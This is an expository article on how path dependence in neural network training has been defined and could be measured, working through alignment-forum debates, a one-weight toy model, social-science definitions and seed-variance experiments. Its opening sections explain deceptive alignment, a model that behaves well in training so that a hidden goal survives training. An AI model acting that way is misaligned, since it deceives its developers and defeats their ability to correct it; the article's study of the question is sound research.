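# Operational definitions of path dependence in neural network training

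## Where the term comes from and what it was first said to mean

In the study of neural networks, path dependence is the claim that the model produced by training depends on how training went, and not only on the data, the network's architecture and the loss that training reduces. The term is used mostly in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Several arguments in that field rely on assumptions about path dependence, such as that a check on a half-trained model still holds for the finished one, or that two laboratories with similar recipes will produce similar models. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger brought the term into these arguments in 2022, and it had more than one meaning almost from the start.

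### What happens in a training run

A neural network computes its outputs from its inputs by means of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from random weights. An algorithm takes a small batch of examples from the data, computes how badly the network does on them (the loss), works out which way each weight would have to move to lower that loss, and moves all of them a small step in that direction. If θₜ stands for the weights after t steps, Bₜ for the next batch and η for the step size, the rule is

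θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ; Bₜ).

This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Large models use refinements of it, but the loop is the same and repeats many thousands of times before the developers stop it. A training process is the full recipe, which consists of the architecture, data, loss, update rule, hyperparameters (settings such as η) and rules for making random choices. A run is one execution of the recipe and produces one model.

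In this formula, the final weights depend on θ₀, on every batch, and on the order in which the batches arrived, because each step starts from the weights the earlier steps produced. The path therefore nearly always affects the raw weights, and the dispute is over whether it affects anything else.

A seed is a number that fixes a training run's random choices, but which choices it fixes varies between experiments. In *PolyPythias* (2025), a set of 45 new training runs for a family of small language models called Pythia, the seed determined both the initial weights and the order of the data. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which concerns models that handle images and text, the seed determined the initial weights and which units were randomly switched off during training. Because of a quirk in the code, it did not affect how the data was shuffled, so all the runs in each group of three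 used the same batches in the same order. A statement that a run was repeated with three seeds therefore doesn't establish whether the data order varied. To separate the effects of initial weights and data order, researchers need runs that differ in one and share the other. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) is one of the works that compare such runs.

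### Why the data do not settle the model

Training data specify what a network should output only on the training inputs, and a large network has enough weights to fit the same data in many ways. Evan Hubinger gives a simple example in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), in which a network learns to sort objects into two classes, and all the blue objects in the training set have one shape and all the red ones another. A rule that looks only at colour and a rule that looks only at shape both classify every training example correctly, and they give different answers only when someone swaps the colours.

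The inductive bias of a training process is whatever decides between models that fit the data equally well. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of Hubinger's argument, compares it to a Bayesian prior, in that a process biased towards simplicity will more often produce the simpler of the models that perform equally well. Hubinger said that gradient descent always finds the colour rule in the colour example, and he attributed this to inductive bias. A commenter with the username TurnTrout objected that image networks end up relying on surface texture because developers train them on small random crops that don't contain whole shapes, and that the same networks reliably learn shape when the crops are more natural. Hubinger replied that it makes no sense to ask whether the data or the bias matters more, since a network could learn almost any algorithm if only one of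 them were fixed. So even in a textbook case, it is hard to identify inductive bias from the result of training alone.

Inputs are on-distribution if they are drawn in the same way as the training data, and off-distribution if they are drawn differently, as the objects with swapped colours are. Two models can behave identically on-distribution and still agree on very little off-distribution.

The same gap exists for goals. A learned objective is the goal, if any, that a trained model's behaviour pursues, and it may differ from the goal its developers trained it on. Hubinger's example was an agent trained to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. The coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right. As long as the coin stayed there, going right looked the same as pursuing the coin.

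Deceptive alignment is the case that worried Hubinger most. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal, for instance by letting the model get through training with that goal intact. On the training inputs it behaves the same way as a model with the intended goal, so nobody can tell the two apart by observing their behavior there. Which one training produces therefore depends on inductive bias, and this is how path dependence came into the argument.

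### Hubinger's two worlds

Hubinger published his talk as an edited transcript on 30 August 2022. He thought that nobody understood the inductive biases of machine learning well, so he took two pictures of how they might work and asked under each how likely deceptive alignment was. (He judged it the likely result in both, by different routes.)

When path dependence is high, different training runs can converge to very different models depending on the path they take. To estimate how probable a final model is, one has to consider what internal structure must exist before it can appear, how many steps lead to it, and how much each step improves performance. When path dependence is low, similar training processes converge to essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on. The data and a general notion of simplicity are then enough to predict the result.

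A listener asked Hubinger why it should matter how training gets from A to B. Hubinger replied that he was assuming all the runs reach the same behaviour on the training data. The runs may still use different algorithms to produce that behaviour, and they may behave differently on other inputs. On this reading, a difference in training performance does not count as path dependence.

Some of his evidence fell outside that limit. As evidence for the high path dependence world, he cited copies of the language model BERT that had the same further training but generalized quite differently, which fits. But he also cited reinforcement learning (training by reward), where the same set-up sometimes learns the task and sometimes learns next to nothing. Those runs differ in training performance, and he had assumed such differences away.

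Hubinger allowed for a continuum between his two worlds, and for a mixed case where similar training processes converge to the same result, which one can also predict from the early part of a run. He leaned "a little bit" towards low path dependence but considered both worlds plausible.

### Eight properties under one name

Soon afterwards Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, turned the contrast into a definition. Path dependence, they wrote, is "the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of the training process" and to its dynamics. They then broke this down into eight properties, which they lettered A to H. (A circuit, in what follows, is a part of the network that carries out some identifiable piece of the computation.)

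- A. Variance across runs: how much the final models differ when only the random seed changes.
- B. Sensitivity to small changes in the set-up: how much they differ when, say, two laboratories use the same broad approach with different details.
- C. Distinct clusters: whether models that differ fall into a few separate types or spread along a continuum.
- D. Stability of clusters: whether a run that has entered one type early stays in it, and returns to it after a small push.
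- E. Predictive power of the mid-training model: whether inspecting a model halfway through reveals how it will turn out.
- F. Sensitivity to early interventions: how much a change in the early or middle stages, such as a few special training examples, alters the final model.
- G. Survival of circuits: whether circuits that form early are still there at the end or give way to new ones.
- H. Closed-form inductive bias: whether one can tell which of two solutions is likelier by examining the solutions themselves, without following training stage by stage. Here a "yes" points to low path dependence.

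These properties differ in kind. A and B compare one run with another, E and G compare a run with its own past, F is about what an experimenter can do to a run, and H is about what kind of theory would be useful. Hebbar and Hubinger wrote that the properties could conceivably vary separately, and that they had grouped them because they "hypothesize without proof that they are correlated". At the end of the post, they guessed that there is probably a single underlying dimension across tasks, architectures and properties, a "General factor of path dependence", much as psychologists speak of a general factor of intelligence.

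One of their diagrams shows how a training process might have some of the properties without others. Some runs acquire feature C and others acquire feature D, and the two exclude each other, so halfway through training the runs appear to have diverged permanently. Then feature E appears late in every run and destroys both C and D. Inspecting the models at the halfway point would have revealed real differences between them, but those differences would not have helped predict anything about the finished models.

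Hebbar and Hubinger also proposed a simpler version based on two questions: how well the properties of a half-trained model predict those of the final model, and how well the final model of one run predicts the final model of another run with slightly different settings. If path dependence is a single scale, the two kinds of predictability must trade off, so high path dependence means a lot of the first and little of the second. Hebbar and Hubinger left open whether this trade-off exists. The mixed case in Hubinger's talk is a process with a lot of both. Such a process seems plausible, since a run that passes through the same stages every time and never discards anything would qualify.

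Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who examined the case for deceptive alignment at length, declined to use the grouping. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he wrote that putting so many distinct properties together creates confusion, and he separated three questions: whether the result would change if the same process ran again from different initial weights, whether it would change under a slightly different process, and whether it matters that SGD has to build a model piece by piece, in some order, rather than jumping straight to a finished one. The answer to the third question could be yes even if every run produced an identical model. Carlsmith compared this to evolution, for which wheels are apparently difficult to produce because it has to proceed in steps. That constraint would remain even if every rerun of evolution ended in the same animals.

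This distinction weakens the evidence for the two worlds. Hubinger had cited work by Chris Mingard and collaborators in support of low path dependence. They found that in some settings SGD produces a given model about as often as one would get it by drawing initial weights at random until a draw fit the training data. If that is right, the training steps hardly matter. But repeated random draws need not give the same model each time. As Carlsmith noted, disagreement between runs, which Hubinger had counted as evidence for high path dependence, is therefore compatible with a result that Hubinger treated as typical of low path dependence. Carlsmith made the converse point about grokking, where a network that has long since fitted its training data suddenly learns an exact general algorithm. Hubinger took the reliability of this outcome as a sign of low path dependence, but the order in which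 the network had to build things may still have determined which algorithm it learned.

### A process or a world

The other early correction concerned the word "world". In a comment under Hebbar and Hubinger's post, Robert Kirk asked whether any one answer could hold across most training processes, and said he thought it more likely that some are highly path dependent and some are not. He added that path dependence is easier to show than its absence. Two runs that end up different are enough to show it, but showing its absence requires establishing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs, and at a fairly abstract level, since their weights will almost never match. Kirk also thought it was more practical to ask about processes, because developers can choose a training process but not which world they are in. Hubinger agreed with him.

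Later measurements support Kirk's way of putting it. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of language models that differed only in their seed. Early in training, the predictions converged sharply and then diverged sharply. The larger models then slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. The effect of the seed therefore depended on the size of the model and the stage of training, even within one family of training processes.

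In *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) still treated high and low path dependence as two separate worlds and worked through their argument for each. The term has also been used in other ways. The physics abstract *Same features, different encodings* (2025), for example, applies it to whether a network that groks a task ends up different from one that learned the same task steadily.

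The comments on the 2022 post already showed how much trouble the loose definition can cause. One reader offered to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, because training results replicate so well. Another disagreed, describing a small network on toy data. If one trains it for about 100 steps with a penalty on the size of its weights and then removes the penalty, the boundary it draws between the classes still shows the effect of those steps at least 5,000 steps later. This reader also argued that good replication proves little. Even if all but one in 10¹⁵ random starting points led to the same final model, picking out the exception would take only about 50 bits of selection, since 2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵, and a simple nudge early in training could supply that much.

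The reader who had offered the bet accepted nearly all of this. He replied that it was very probably possible to push a run deliberately into a different final state, but he would not call that path dependence, because the path makes practically no difference for runs that start in the usual way. The two still disagreed about whether training is path dependent, even though by then they expected the same results from the same experiments.

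## How to turn path dependence into something measurable

The two readers could have settled their argument by saying which number each had in mind. There are at least four reasonable candidates, and for the same training process some can be close to zero while others are close to their maximum. To define any of them, we need to describe a training run in a way that separates the things that can vary.

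### A run as a function

Write the finished model m as

m = F(D, h, θ₀, π, u).

A trained model can be written as m = F(D, h, θ₀, π, u), where F is the training loop, D is the data, h covers the architecture, loss and hyperparameters, θ₀ is the set of initial weights, π is the order in which the data arrive, and u is any intervention during the run. Fixing all five inputs fixes the result, apart from small rounding differences in parallel hardware. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) uses a shorter version that applies a training step to the initial weights T times and represents all the randomness along the way with a single symbol, ξ. A claim of path dependence is a claim about how some property of m responds to changes in θ₀, π, u or some detail of h. Dependence on D alone is not in dispute, since everyone expects different data to give a different model.

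A model small enough to solve by hand helps here. It has one weight, w. It takes two numbers, a and b, and outputs w²a + wb. Every training example has a = 1, b = 0 and a target output of 1, so the squared error is

L(w) = (w² − 1)².

This loss is zero at w = +1 and w = −1, and rises to 1 between them at w = 0. Both solutions output 1 on the training inputs. On an input with a = 0 and b = 1, one outputs 1 and the other −1, so the sign of w affects the output only on off-distribution inputs.

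Let the weight follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no randomness from batches:

dw/dt = −4w(w² − 1).

The right-hand side is zero at w = 0, so the weight can never change sign. Positive initial weights go to +1 and negative ones go to −1. If the initial weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, about 97.7% of runs end at +1 and 2.3% at −1.

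### What has to be stated first

Measuring path dependence requires choosing a cause, meaning the input of F that varies, and a distribution for it. In the one-weight model, the cause is the initial weight. If its mean were 0 instead of 2, half the runs would end at each solution, even with the same loss and training rule. The measured difference between runs therefore depends on the distribution of the initial weight as well as on the loss.

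The experimenter also has to say what stays constant, including things that are easy to overlook, such as momentum. Most optimizers keep this running average of past gradients, in which the weight of an old gradient is multiplied by a factor β at every step. In their survey *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) calculate that a gradient loses half its influence after about 7 steps if β is 0.9 and after about 69 steps if β is 0.99. Two runs with the same weights and the same next batch can therefore take different steps if their momentum differs. To isolate a single cause, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend changing one source of history dependence at a time, for example clearing the momentum while keeping the exact order of the data.

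The experimenter then chooses an outcome, the property g(m) to compare between runs. A pairing consists of a cause and an outcome, such as initialization and off-distribution behaviour. In the one-weight model, runs can differ if the outcome is the sign of w, but not if it is the final training loss, which is zero at both final values of w.

Measuring path dependence requires a distance d between outcomes. For the sign of w, d can be 0 if two runs agree and 1 if they do not. Large networks allow more choices of d, and Kwok and colleagues used four. The first was the plain distance between the two sets of weights. The second was the loss barrier, which is the most that the loss rises above a linear interpolation between its end values along the straight line from one set of weights to the other. (Between w = +1 and w = −1 the barrier is 1, the height of the hump.) The third was the barrier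 after reordering the neurons of one network to match the other, since two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. The fourth compared the networks' internal representations. Weight distance and barrier rose together in small image networks but had little or no correlation in fine-tuned language models, so two studies could easily reach different conclusions if one reported only weight distance and the other only the barrier.

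A definition must also state when training stops. Suppose the distance is |w − w′|, the gap between two weights. Its average is about 1.13 at the start of training and about 0.09 once the runs have converged. The stopping point also affects how to interpret a diagram in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, the 2022 post that divided path dependence into eight properties. Hebbar and Hubinger drew a process with two possible end states as an example of high path dependence. They added that a route from one end state to the other might exist, but that training stops before any run takes it. With more training, the same process might count as an example of low path dependence.

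### Four quantities

Let Y be the outcome of a run, so that Y = g(m). The spread is the expected distance between two runs whose cause comes from independent draws:

spread = E[d(Y, Y′)].

In the one-weight model, two runs disagree when one start is positive and the other negative, which happens with probability 2 × 0.977 × 0.023. They disagree off-distribution about 4.4% of the time. (When several causes vary together, one can go on to ask how much of the spread each contributes.)

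Estimating the spread requires only reruns, but a small sample can miss rare outcomes. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest at least five seeds on small and medium benchmarks and at least three on compute-intensive ones. Five runs of the one-weight model have an 89% chance of all ending at +1, and a 95% chance of seeing −1 at least once requires about 130 runs. More generally, five runs that all agree are statistically compatible with a minority outcome that occurs up to 45% of the time. To support a claim of no difference, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend fixing in advance a margin too small to matter, then showing that the confidence interval lies wholly inside it. This turns Robert Kirk's point that low path dependence is hard to show into a practical test, and it shows how many runs such a claim would need.

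The intervention effect compares a run with a copy of itself in which someone has changed one thing:

effect(u) = E[d(Y(u), Y)].

Both runs share the same initial weights and random choices, and differ only in u. Suppose the intervention subtracts 3 from the initial weight. The initial weights then have mean −1, and about 84% of runs end at −1. Without the intervention, 2.3% of all runs would have ended there anyway, so the intervention changes the outcome of about 82% of runs.

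Sevetlidis and Pavlidis define a similar quantity. They fix the recipe, the number of updates, the metric and the evaluation inputs, then average over seeds the metric with the intervention minus the metric without it. With a signed metric such as accuracy, changes in opposite directions cancel. If the starts in the one-weight model had mean 0 and someone reversed the sign of every start, every run would change its outcome, but half would still end at +1, so the average effect would be zero. Their framework also allows the metric to be a distance between the two models' predictions, which avoids this cancellation.

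Reachability is the largest intervention effect available within a budget B:

reach(B) = max effect(u), over all u with cost(u) ≤ B.

The size of an intervention might be measured by the number of steps, the number of special training examples or the size of a change to the weights. In the one-weight model, it can be the size of a shift in the starting weight. A shift of up to 1 can change the outcome of 14% of runs, up to 2 can change 48%, up to 3 can change 82%, and up to 4 can change 95%. The effect also depends on when the shift is applied. A shift of 0.9 at the start changes 11% of runs, but after the runs have converged it changes none, because a weight moved from 1 to 0.1 returns to 1. A late shift of 1.1 changes every run that had settled at +1.

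A maximum over all interventions is hard to measure. If an experimenter tries ten interventions and one works, reachability is at least as large as the value measured for that one, but if all ten fail, an untried intervention might still work.

Mid-run predictability is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that a measurement Mₜ, taken at time t, removes:

predictability(t) = 1 − H(Y | Mₜ) / H(Y).

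H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(Y | Mₜ) is the average uncertainty that remains after the measurement. In the one-weight model, H(Y) is only about 0.16 bits, because always guessing +1 would be right 97.7% of the time. Forecasts can therefore be very accurate without any measurement, which is why predictability is defined as a share of the uncertainty rather than as accuracy. Knowing the sign of w at the start or at any later time removes all the uncertainty, so predictability is 1. The training loss is useless as a measurement once the runs have converged, because it is then zero in all of them. Predictability therefore depends on what the inspector can measure as well as on the training process.

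When the initial weight is paired with off-distribution behaviour, spread is low, but reachability (with a budget of 3 or more) and predictability are high.

*Mode Dynamics* (2026) uses the term for something other than these quantities. It adds up the small changes that each training step makes to a network's output, then repeats the sum with every step's effect calculated as if the network still had its initial weights. A gap between the two sums indicates path dependence. The paper states that this test doesn't compare alternative training paths. For a one-weight run that goes from w = 2 to w = 1, the first sum gives the true output of 1 on a training input and the second gives 0, so the test indicates path dependence. On the off-distribution input, where the output is just w, both sums give 1 and the test indicates none, even though this is the output that depends on where the run began.

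### The fifty bits

These quantities settle most of the 2022 exchange, because the two readers were making claims about different ones. The reader who offered to bet on "basically no path dependence" meant spread, and the replicability of training results is evidence about that. The reader who took the other side meant reachability, and his early nudge was an L1 penalty, which adds the weights' absolute values to the loss.

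The one-weight model can reproduce his full argument. If the mean of the starting distribution is moved from 2 to about 7.9, the chance of a negative start falls to roughly one in 10¹⁵, which corresponds to the 50 bits he mentioned. Two ordinary runs will then almost never disagree. Adding an L1 penalty λ|w| with λ above about 1.54, the steepest slope on the inner sides of the hump, drives the weight to zero from any start. When the penalty is removed, even slight noise in the updates sends about half the runs to each side. The penalty was not designed to favor −1, but it raises the probability of that outcome from roughly one in 10¹⁵ to about one in two.

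In this example, "50 bits" sounds more demanding than it is, because the number of bits measures how rare an outcome is under random starts, not how hard it is to bring about on purpose. It determines how many reruns someone would need to get the outcome by luck. With the mean at 2, ending at −1 is a 5.5-bit event, and a shift of 2 makes it happen in half the runs. With the mean at 7.9, it is a 50-bit event, and a shift of 7.9 has the same effect. The number of bits is about nine times larger in the second case, but the shift needed is only about four times larger.

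Both readers were right about this kind of process, but how common such processes are is still an open question. The second reader judged that the boundary produced by the L1 penalty is very unlikely to arise from a random start, and only a large number of ordinary runs could confirm this.

Kwok and colleagues offer evidence from larger networks. They trained an image classifier, copied it partway through, perturbed the copy's weights by a chosen amount, and continued training both networks with identical noise. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to lead the two networks to solutions with a barrier between them. Half a per cent of the way through, the same small perturbations had much less effect. After half of training, only very large perturbations, at 10% of the scale of the initial weights, still produced a barrier. Earlier experiments had found that networks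 become stable to ordinary training noise after the first few passes through the data. From then on, data order causes little spread as measured by this distance, but a larger perturbation still leads to a different solution. However, a barrier between two networks does not show that they behave differently on new inputs, and random changes to the weights are cruder than any change a developer would make deliberately.

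Another reader of the post suggested that path dependence might be low for loss and "moderate-to-high for specific representations and behaviours". This suggestion changes the outcome being measured rather than the quantity used to measure it, and it is compatible with what both sides of the bet expected.

### Agreement between runs and agreement over time

Hebbar and Hubinger left open whether consistency between runs trades off against consistency over time. The one-weight model shows that this trade-off isn't necessary. Two further changes to the training are enough to produce every combination of the two kinds of consistency.

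One change temporarily tilts the loss by adding −2w halfway through training. The tilt is steep enough to remove the solution on the negative side, so every weight moves to the positive side and stays there after the tilt is removed. The other change adds temporary noise, strong enough in the second half of training to knock the weight back and forth across the hump many times before the noise fades.

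| Start | Second half of training | Two runs disagree at the end | Sign halfway matches sign at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 2 | Unchanged | 4.4% | 100% |
| Mean 0 | Unchanged | 50% | 100% |
| Mean 0 | Tilt | 0% | 50% |
| Mean 0 | Strong noise, then none | 50% | 50% |

When the runs start around 2, most of them end up the same, and each stays consistent with its own earlier state. When they start around 0 and nothing else changes, they split evenly and each run stays on its side, which is what most people picture as "path dependence". The tilt makes all the runs end up the same, but inspecting them halfway no longer helps predict the outcome. It corresponds to the late feature in Hebbar and Hubinger's diagram that erases all the earlier differences between runs. With the noise, the runs end up different, but nothing visible at the halfway point indicates which way any of them will go.

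The third row also shows that "consistency over time" is ambiguous. It can mean that the midpoint of a run predicts the end or that it resembles the end, and the table reports resemblance. After the tilt, the final outcome is certain, so anyone who knows the training process can predict it without looking at a run. The formula for predictability is then undefined because H(Y) is zero. But in half the runs, the property present at the midpoint did not survive to the end.

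Real training seems to resemble the tilt in some ways. A commenter on the 2022 post pointed to induction heads, which are circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Language models of various sizes and architectures form them suddenly, at about the same point in training. Someone inspecting the models just before that point would miss a circuit that all the finished models share. The commenter added that, anecdotally, the timing is very sensitive to how the model encodes the positions of words, so even this regularity holds only for small enough changes to the set-up.

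### Definitions from social science

Social scientists had already faced a similar confusion. They use path dependence to explain why a country keeps an institution, or an industry keeps a technology, that it might not choose if it were starting again. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complained that the term had become a fashionable way of claiming that history matters, and proposed several exact definitions to replace it. He describes a process with a rule that determines the next outcome, or the probabilities of the possible next outcomes, from the history so far. Most of his examples involve repeatedly drawing a coloured ball from an urn.

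Page's best-known distinction is between processes that depend on the order of past events and those that depend only on the set of them. In the Pólya process, an urn starts with one maroon and one brown ball, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. The urn can settle at any ratio of colours, so its history matters, but the chance of drawing maroon next depends only on how many of each colour have been drawn. Page calls such a process "phat-dependent" (an anagram of "path") and keeps "path-dependent" for processes in which the order can matter as well.

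This distinction carries over to training directly. The set of past examples is the data, on which any model should depend, and their order is π. Order matters in gradient descent because the steps do not commute. Take one step on batch A and one on batch B, with gradients g_A and g_B and curvature matrices H_A and H_B, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. To leading order in the step size η, the two possible orders end up

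η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

apart. For one pair of small steps this is tiny, and the question is whether such differences grow or die out over a whole run.

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested whether the order of training data matters when the data itself stays the same, using small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each pair of networks began with identical weights. One network trained on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, the other trained on them in the reverse order, and then both trained on the same sequence of batches containing all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and finished within 0.2 percentage points of each other. They still disagreed on about 3.1% of predictions, and their internal representations differed by 0.139 on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement. In a separate experiment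 with five pairs, a difference of 0.190 remained after 50,000 shared updates. Mutlu claims only that the difference persists over the training he measured. A useful baseline for the 0.139 would be the difference between two networks trained on the tasks in the same order but with the examples shuffled differently within each task, because Kwok and colleagues found that almost any change near the start of training leads to a different network.

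Page also separates dependence on early events from dependence on recent ones. In his Founder Process, the first ball drawn decides the colour of all later ones. The one-weight model works the same way, with a weight instead of an urn. At the other extreme, only the last few draws matter. Neural networks can also depend heavily on recent events, since training on a new task often ruins performance on an old one, so Mutlu added the shared final phase to keep the most recent task from dominating the comparison. Page warns against confusing dependence on early events with sensitivity to initial conditions, in which a deterministic process magnifies a small difference in its starting point. Early random events, in his sense, only change the odds of what comes later. Kwok and colleagues removed the randomness from training after the perturbation, so they were measuring sensitivity to initial conditions.

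Page calls a process state-dependent if a finite list of possible states contains everything about the past that bears on the future. He requires the list to be fixed and finite because any process can be made to look state-dependent by counting its whole history as the state. Enlarging the state has a sounder basis in training. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis observe that the next step depends only on the current state if that state includes the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the position in the data order and any other stored quantities. So two runs that reach exactly the same full checkpoint have the same future, however they got there. Path dependence in training therefore has to be a claim about different checkpoints and whether the differences between them last.

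Page's usage supports the reader of the 2022 bet who looked at spread. He discusses the competition between petrol, steam and electric cars a century ago, in which each technology became more attractive as more people adopted it. Page doubts that the outcome was path-dependent, although people often take this kind of self-reinforcement as proof of path dependence. He thinks petrol would have won almost every time if history were rerun a million times, because its advantages grew fastest. He does not ask what a well-timed subsidy for electric cars would have done, which is a question about reachability.

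Page's distinction between outcomes and long-run equilibria, which he considers perhaps the most important, carries over least well to neural network training. In his Balancing Process, each draw from an urn adds a ball of the opposite colour. The next draw depends on the past, but the two colours always approach equal proportions. Page calls this outcome dependence without equilibrium dependence, because the long-run distribution is the same whatever happened early on. He cites a theorem that guarantees this for any process with finitely many states and fixed rules in which every state is reachable from every other.

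Gradient flow in the one-weight model fails the last condition because no run can get from −1 to +1. Adding a little constant random noise to the motion makes the crossing possible. In the long run, the weight then spends half its time on each side wherever it started, so equilibrium dependence disappears and history no longer matters in Page's sense. But the spread rises to 50%, its maximum, because two runs observed late enough agree only by chance.

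Whether anyone would see this depends on how long a crossing takes. If the noise's characteristic energy is a twentieth of the hump's height, the average wait is about 5 × 10⁸ units of time, while a run needs about one unit to settle into a solution. Any realistic experiment would stop long before the first crossing and find a spread still close to 4.4%. Page acknowledges that an equilibrium can take so long to arrive that it is meaningless as a prediction. The theorem also does not apply to most real training, because developers usually shrink the step size towards zero before they stop, which changes the rules as training goes on.

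## Random causes: initialization, data order and other noise

In the one-weight model, only the starting weight was random. A real training run involves random choices from start to finish, and a model can be sensitive to one kind of choice but not to another.

### Where chance enters a run

The first random choice is the initialization. The training program draws starting weights from a fixed distribution, usually a normal distribution centred on zero. It draws nearly all the weights this way when a network starts from scratch. In fine-tuning, where developers continue training a finished model on a new task, it may draw only the weights of a small layer that they add on top.

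The program then shuffles the examples and splits them into batches, often repeating this before each epoch (one pass through the data). The shuffle determines both the order of the batches and which examples share a batch.

Many developers add noise on purpose. Augmentation randomly alters the training examples, for instance by flipping or cropping images, to make them more varied. Dropout switches off random units in the network at each step, which reduces its reliance on any small group of units.

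Hardware adds noise through rounding. A graphics processor sums long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change from one execution to the next. Because computers round after each addition, the order affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) tested this noise in cuDNN, a library of low-level operations that many training programs use. In one test, it changed an operation's output by 0.003%. Setting a random seed does not control this noise, but users can switch it off if they accept a slowdown of about 15%.

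### Why one seed is not enough

Suppose that seed 1 fixes both an initialization and a data order, and seed 2 fixes another of each. If the two runs differ, nobody can tell which of the two causes was responsible. If they agree, that may not mean much either. Here are invented accuracies for two initializations and two orders:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization 1 | 60% | 20% |
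| Initialization 2 | 20% | 60% |

Someone who runs only seeds 1 and 2 gets 60% in both the top left and bottom right cells and finds no spread. Someone who keeps order 1 and changes the initialization sees accuracy fall by 40 points and may attribute the fall to the initialization. Keeping initialization 1 and changing the order produces the same fall, but now the order seems to be the cause.

A crossed design avoids this by running every initialization with every order. Let Yᵢⱼ be the outcome with initialization i and order j, and let μ be the average of the whole table. Then

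Yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ.

Here αᵢ is how far the average of row i lies from μ, βⱼ is the same for column j, and γᵢⱼ is whatever remains, which statisticians call the interaction. In a full grid the variances add up:

Var(Y) = Var(α) + Var(β) + Var(γ).

In the invented table, every row and column averages 40, so every α and β is zero. Each γ is +20 or −20, so the interaction accounts for the entire variance of 400. The two initializations do equally well on average, as do the two orders, and accuracy depends only on which initialization is paired with which order.

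(If the distance between two runs is the squared difference in their outcomes, the spread is twice the variance, so the same formula divides up the spread.)

The table also shows that the variances measured by changing one cause at a time cannot be shares of the total. Changing only the initialization gives a variance of 400, and changing only the data order gives another 400, which add up to twice the true total.

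A full grid of N initializations and N data orders takes N² runs, which is infeasible for a large model. Pairs of runs are enough if only the average effects are needed. The covariance between two runs that share only their initialization equals Var(α), and the covariance between two runs that share only their data order equals Var(β).

### A grid of BERT runs

In an early experiment that is still one of the clearest of this kind, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*) fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times. They crossed 25 initializations with 25 data orders on each of three small tasks (recognizing paraphrases, logical entailment and grammatical sentences), and 15 of each on a larger task, judging the sentiment of film reviews. The initializations differed only in the new final layer, which had 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights.

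The best entailment run reached 77.3% accuracy, against about 70% in earlier publications that used the same model. The standard deviation was 6.9 percentage points over all the entailment runs, and it averaged 6.6 among runs that shared an initialization and 6.7 among runs that shared a data order. Dodge and colleagues concluded that initialization and data order contribute comparably to the variance.

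Initialization and data order both contribute to the variance, but on average each contributes rather little by itself. If each had supplied half the variance and the two effects had simply added up, fixing either one would have cut the standard deviation to about 4.9 points. Converted to variances, the published standard deviations attribute roughly 9% of the variance on the entailment task to initialization and roughly 6% to order. The largest figures on any task are about 21% for initialization (grammar) and about a quarter for order (sentiment). The rest, at least two thirds of the variance on each task, is interaction or leftover noise, which the grid can't separate because it has only one run in each cell.

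Some draws seemed to be good in general. One initialization came first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last, which would rarely happen by luck. The significance tests are weaker evidence. They compare the best and worst initialization, and the best and worst order, on each task, and all eight comparisons are significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. But 25 candidates make 300 possible pairs, and picking the most extreme pair after seeing the results makes a low p-value likely. After a Bonferroni correction, which is strict, two of the eight remain significant.

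On the three small tasks, some runs failed and scored about the same as always guessing the most common label. Much of the variance on these tasks therefore reflects whether training worked at all. Hubinger set aside this kind of difference by assuming that all runs reach the same performance in training. The failures were visible early. Partway through the first of three epochs, the ranking of the runs was already close to the final ranking, so mid-run predictability was high even though the spread was large.

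### One bit in one weight

Summers and Dinneen compared more sources of chance but varied only one at a time. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, and gave each source its own seed or switch, so they could vary one over 100 runs while keeping the others at a single setting. They also tried the smallest possible change to an initialization, moving one randomly chosen weight to the next number that the 32-bit format can represent. One such change took a weight from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

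| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy, in points | Test images on which two models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Hardware noise | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

If the four sources had separate effects that added up, varying all of them would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.47 points. The measured value is 0.26, hardly more than any one source produces alone. The invented table has the same pattern, with each cause appearing to account for all of the variation.

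The last row suggests why. In the example that Summers and Dinneen followed step by step, a one-bit change shifted accuracy by 0.18 points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end, both networks were back at about 90%, but they were different networks. Any disturbance to the weights, however small, sets off this process, and its source then makes little difference. The result is as if the run had been sampled again from the same distribution. There is therefore no useful answer to what share of the spread is due to initialization, because any one source can produce the spread without the others.

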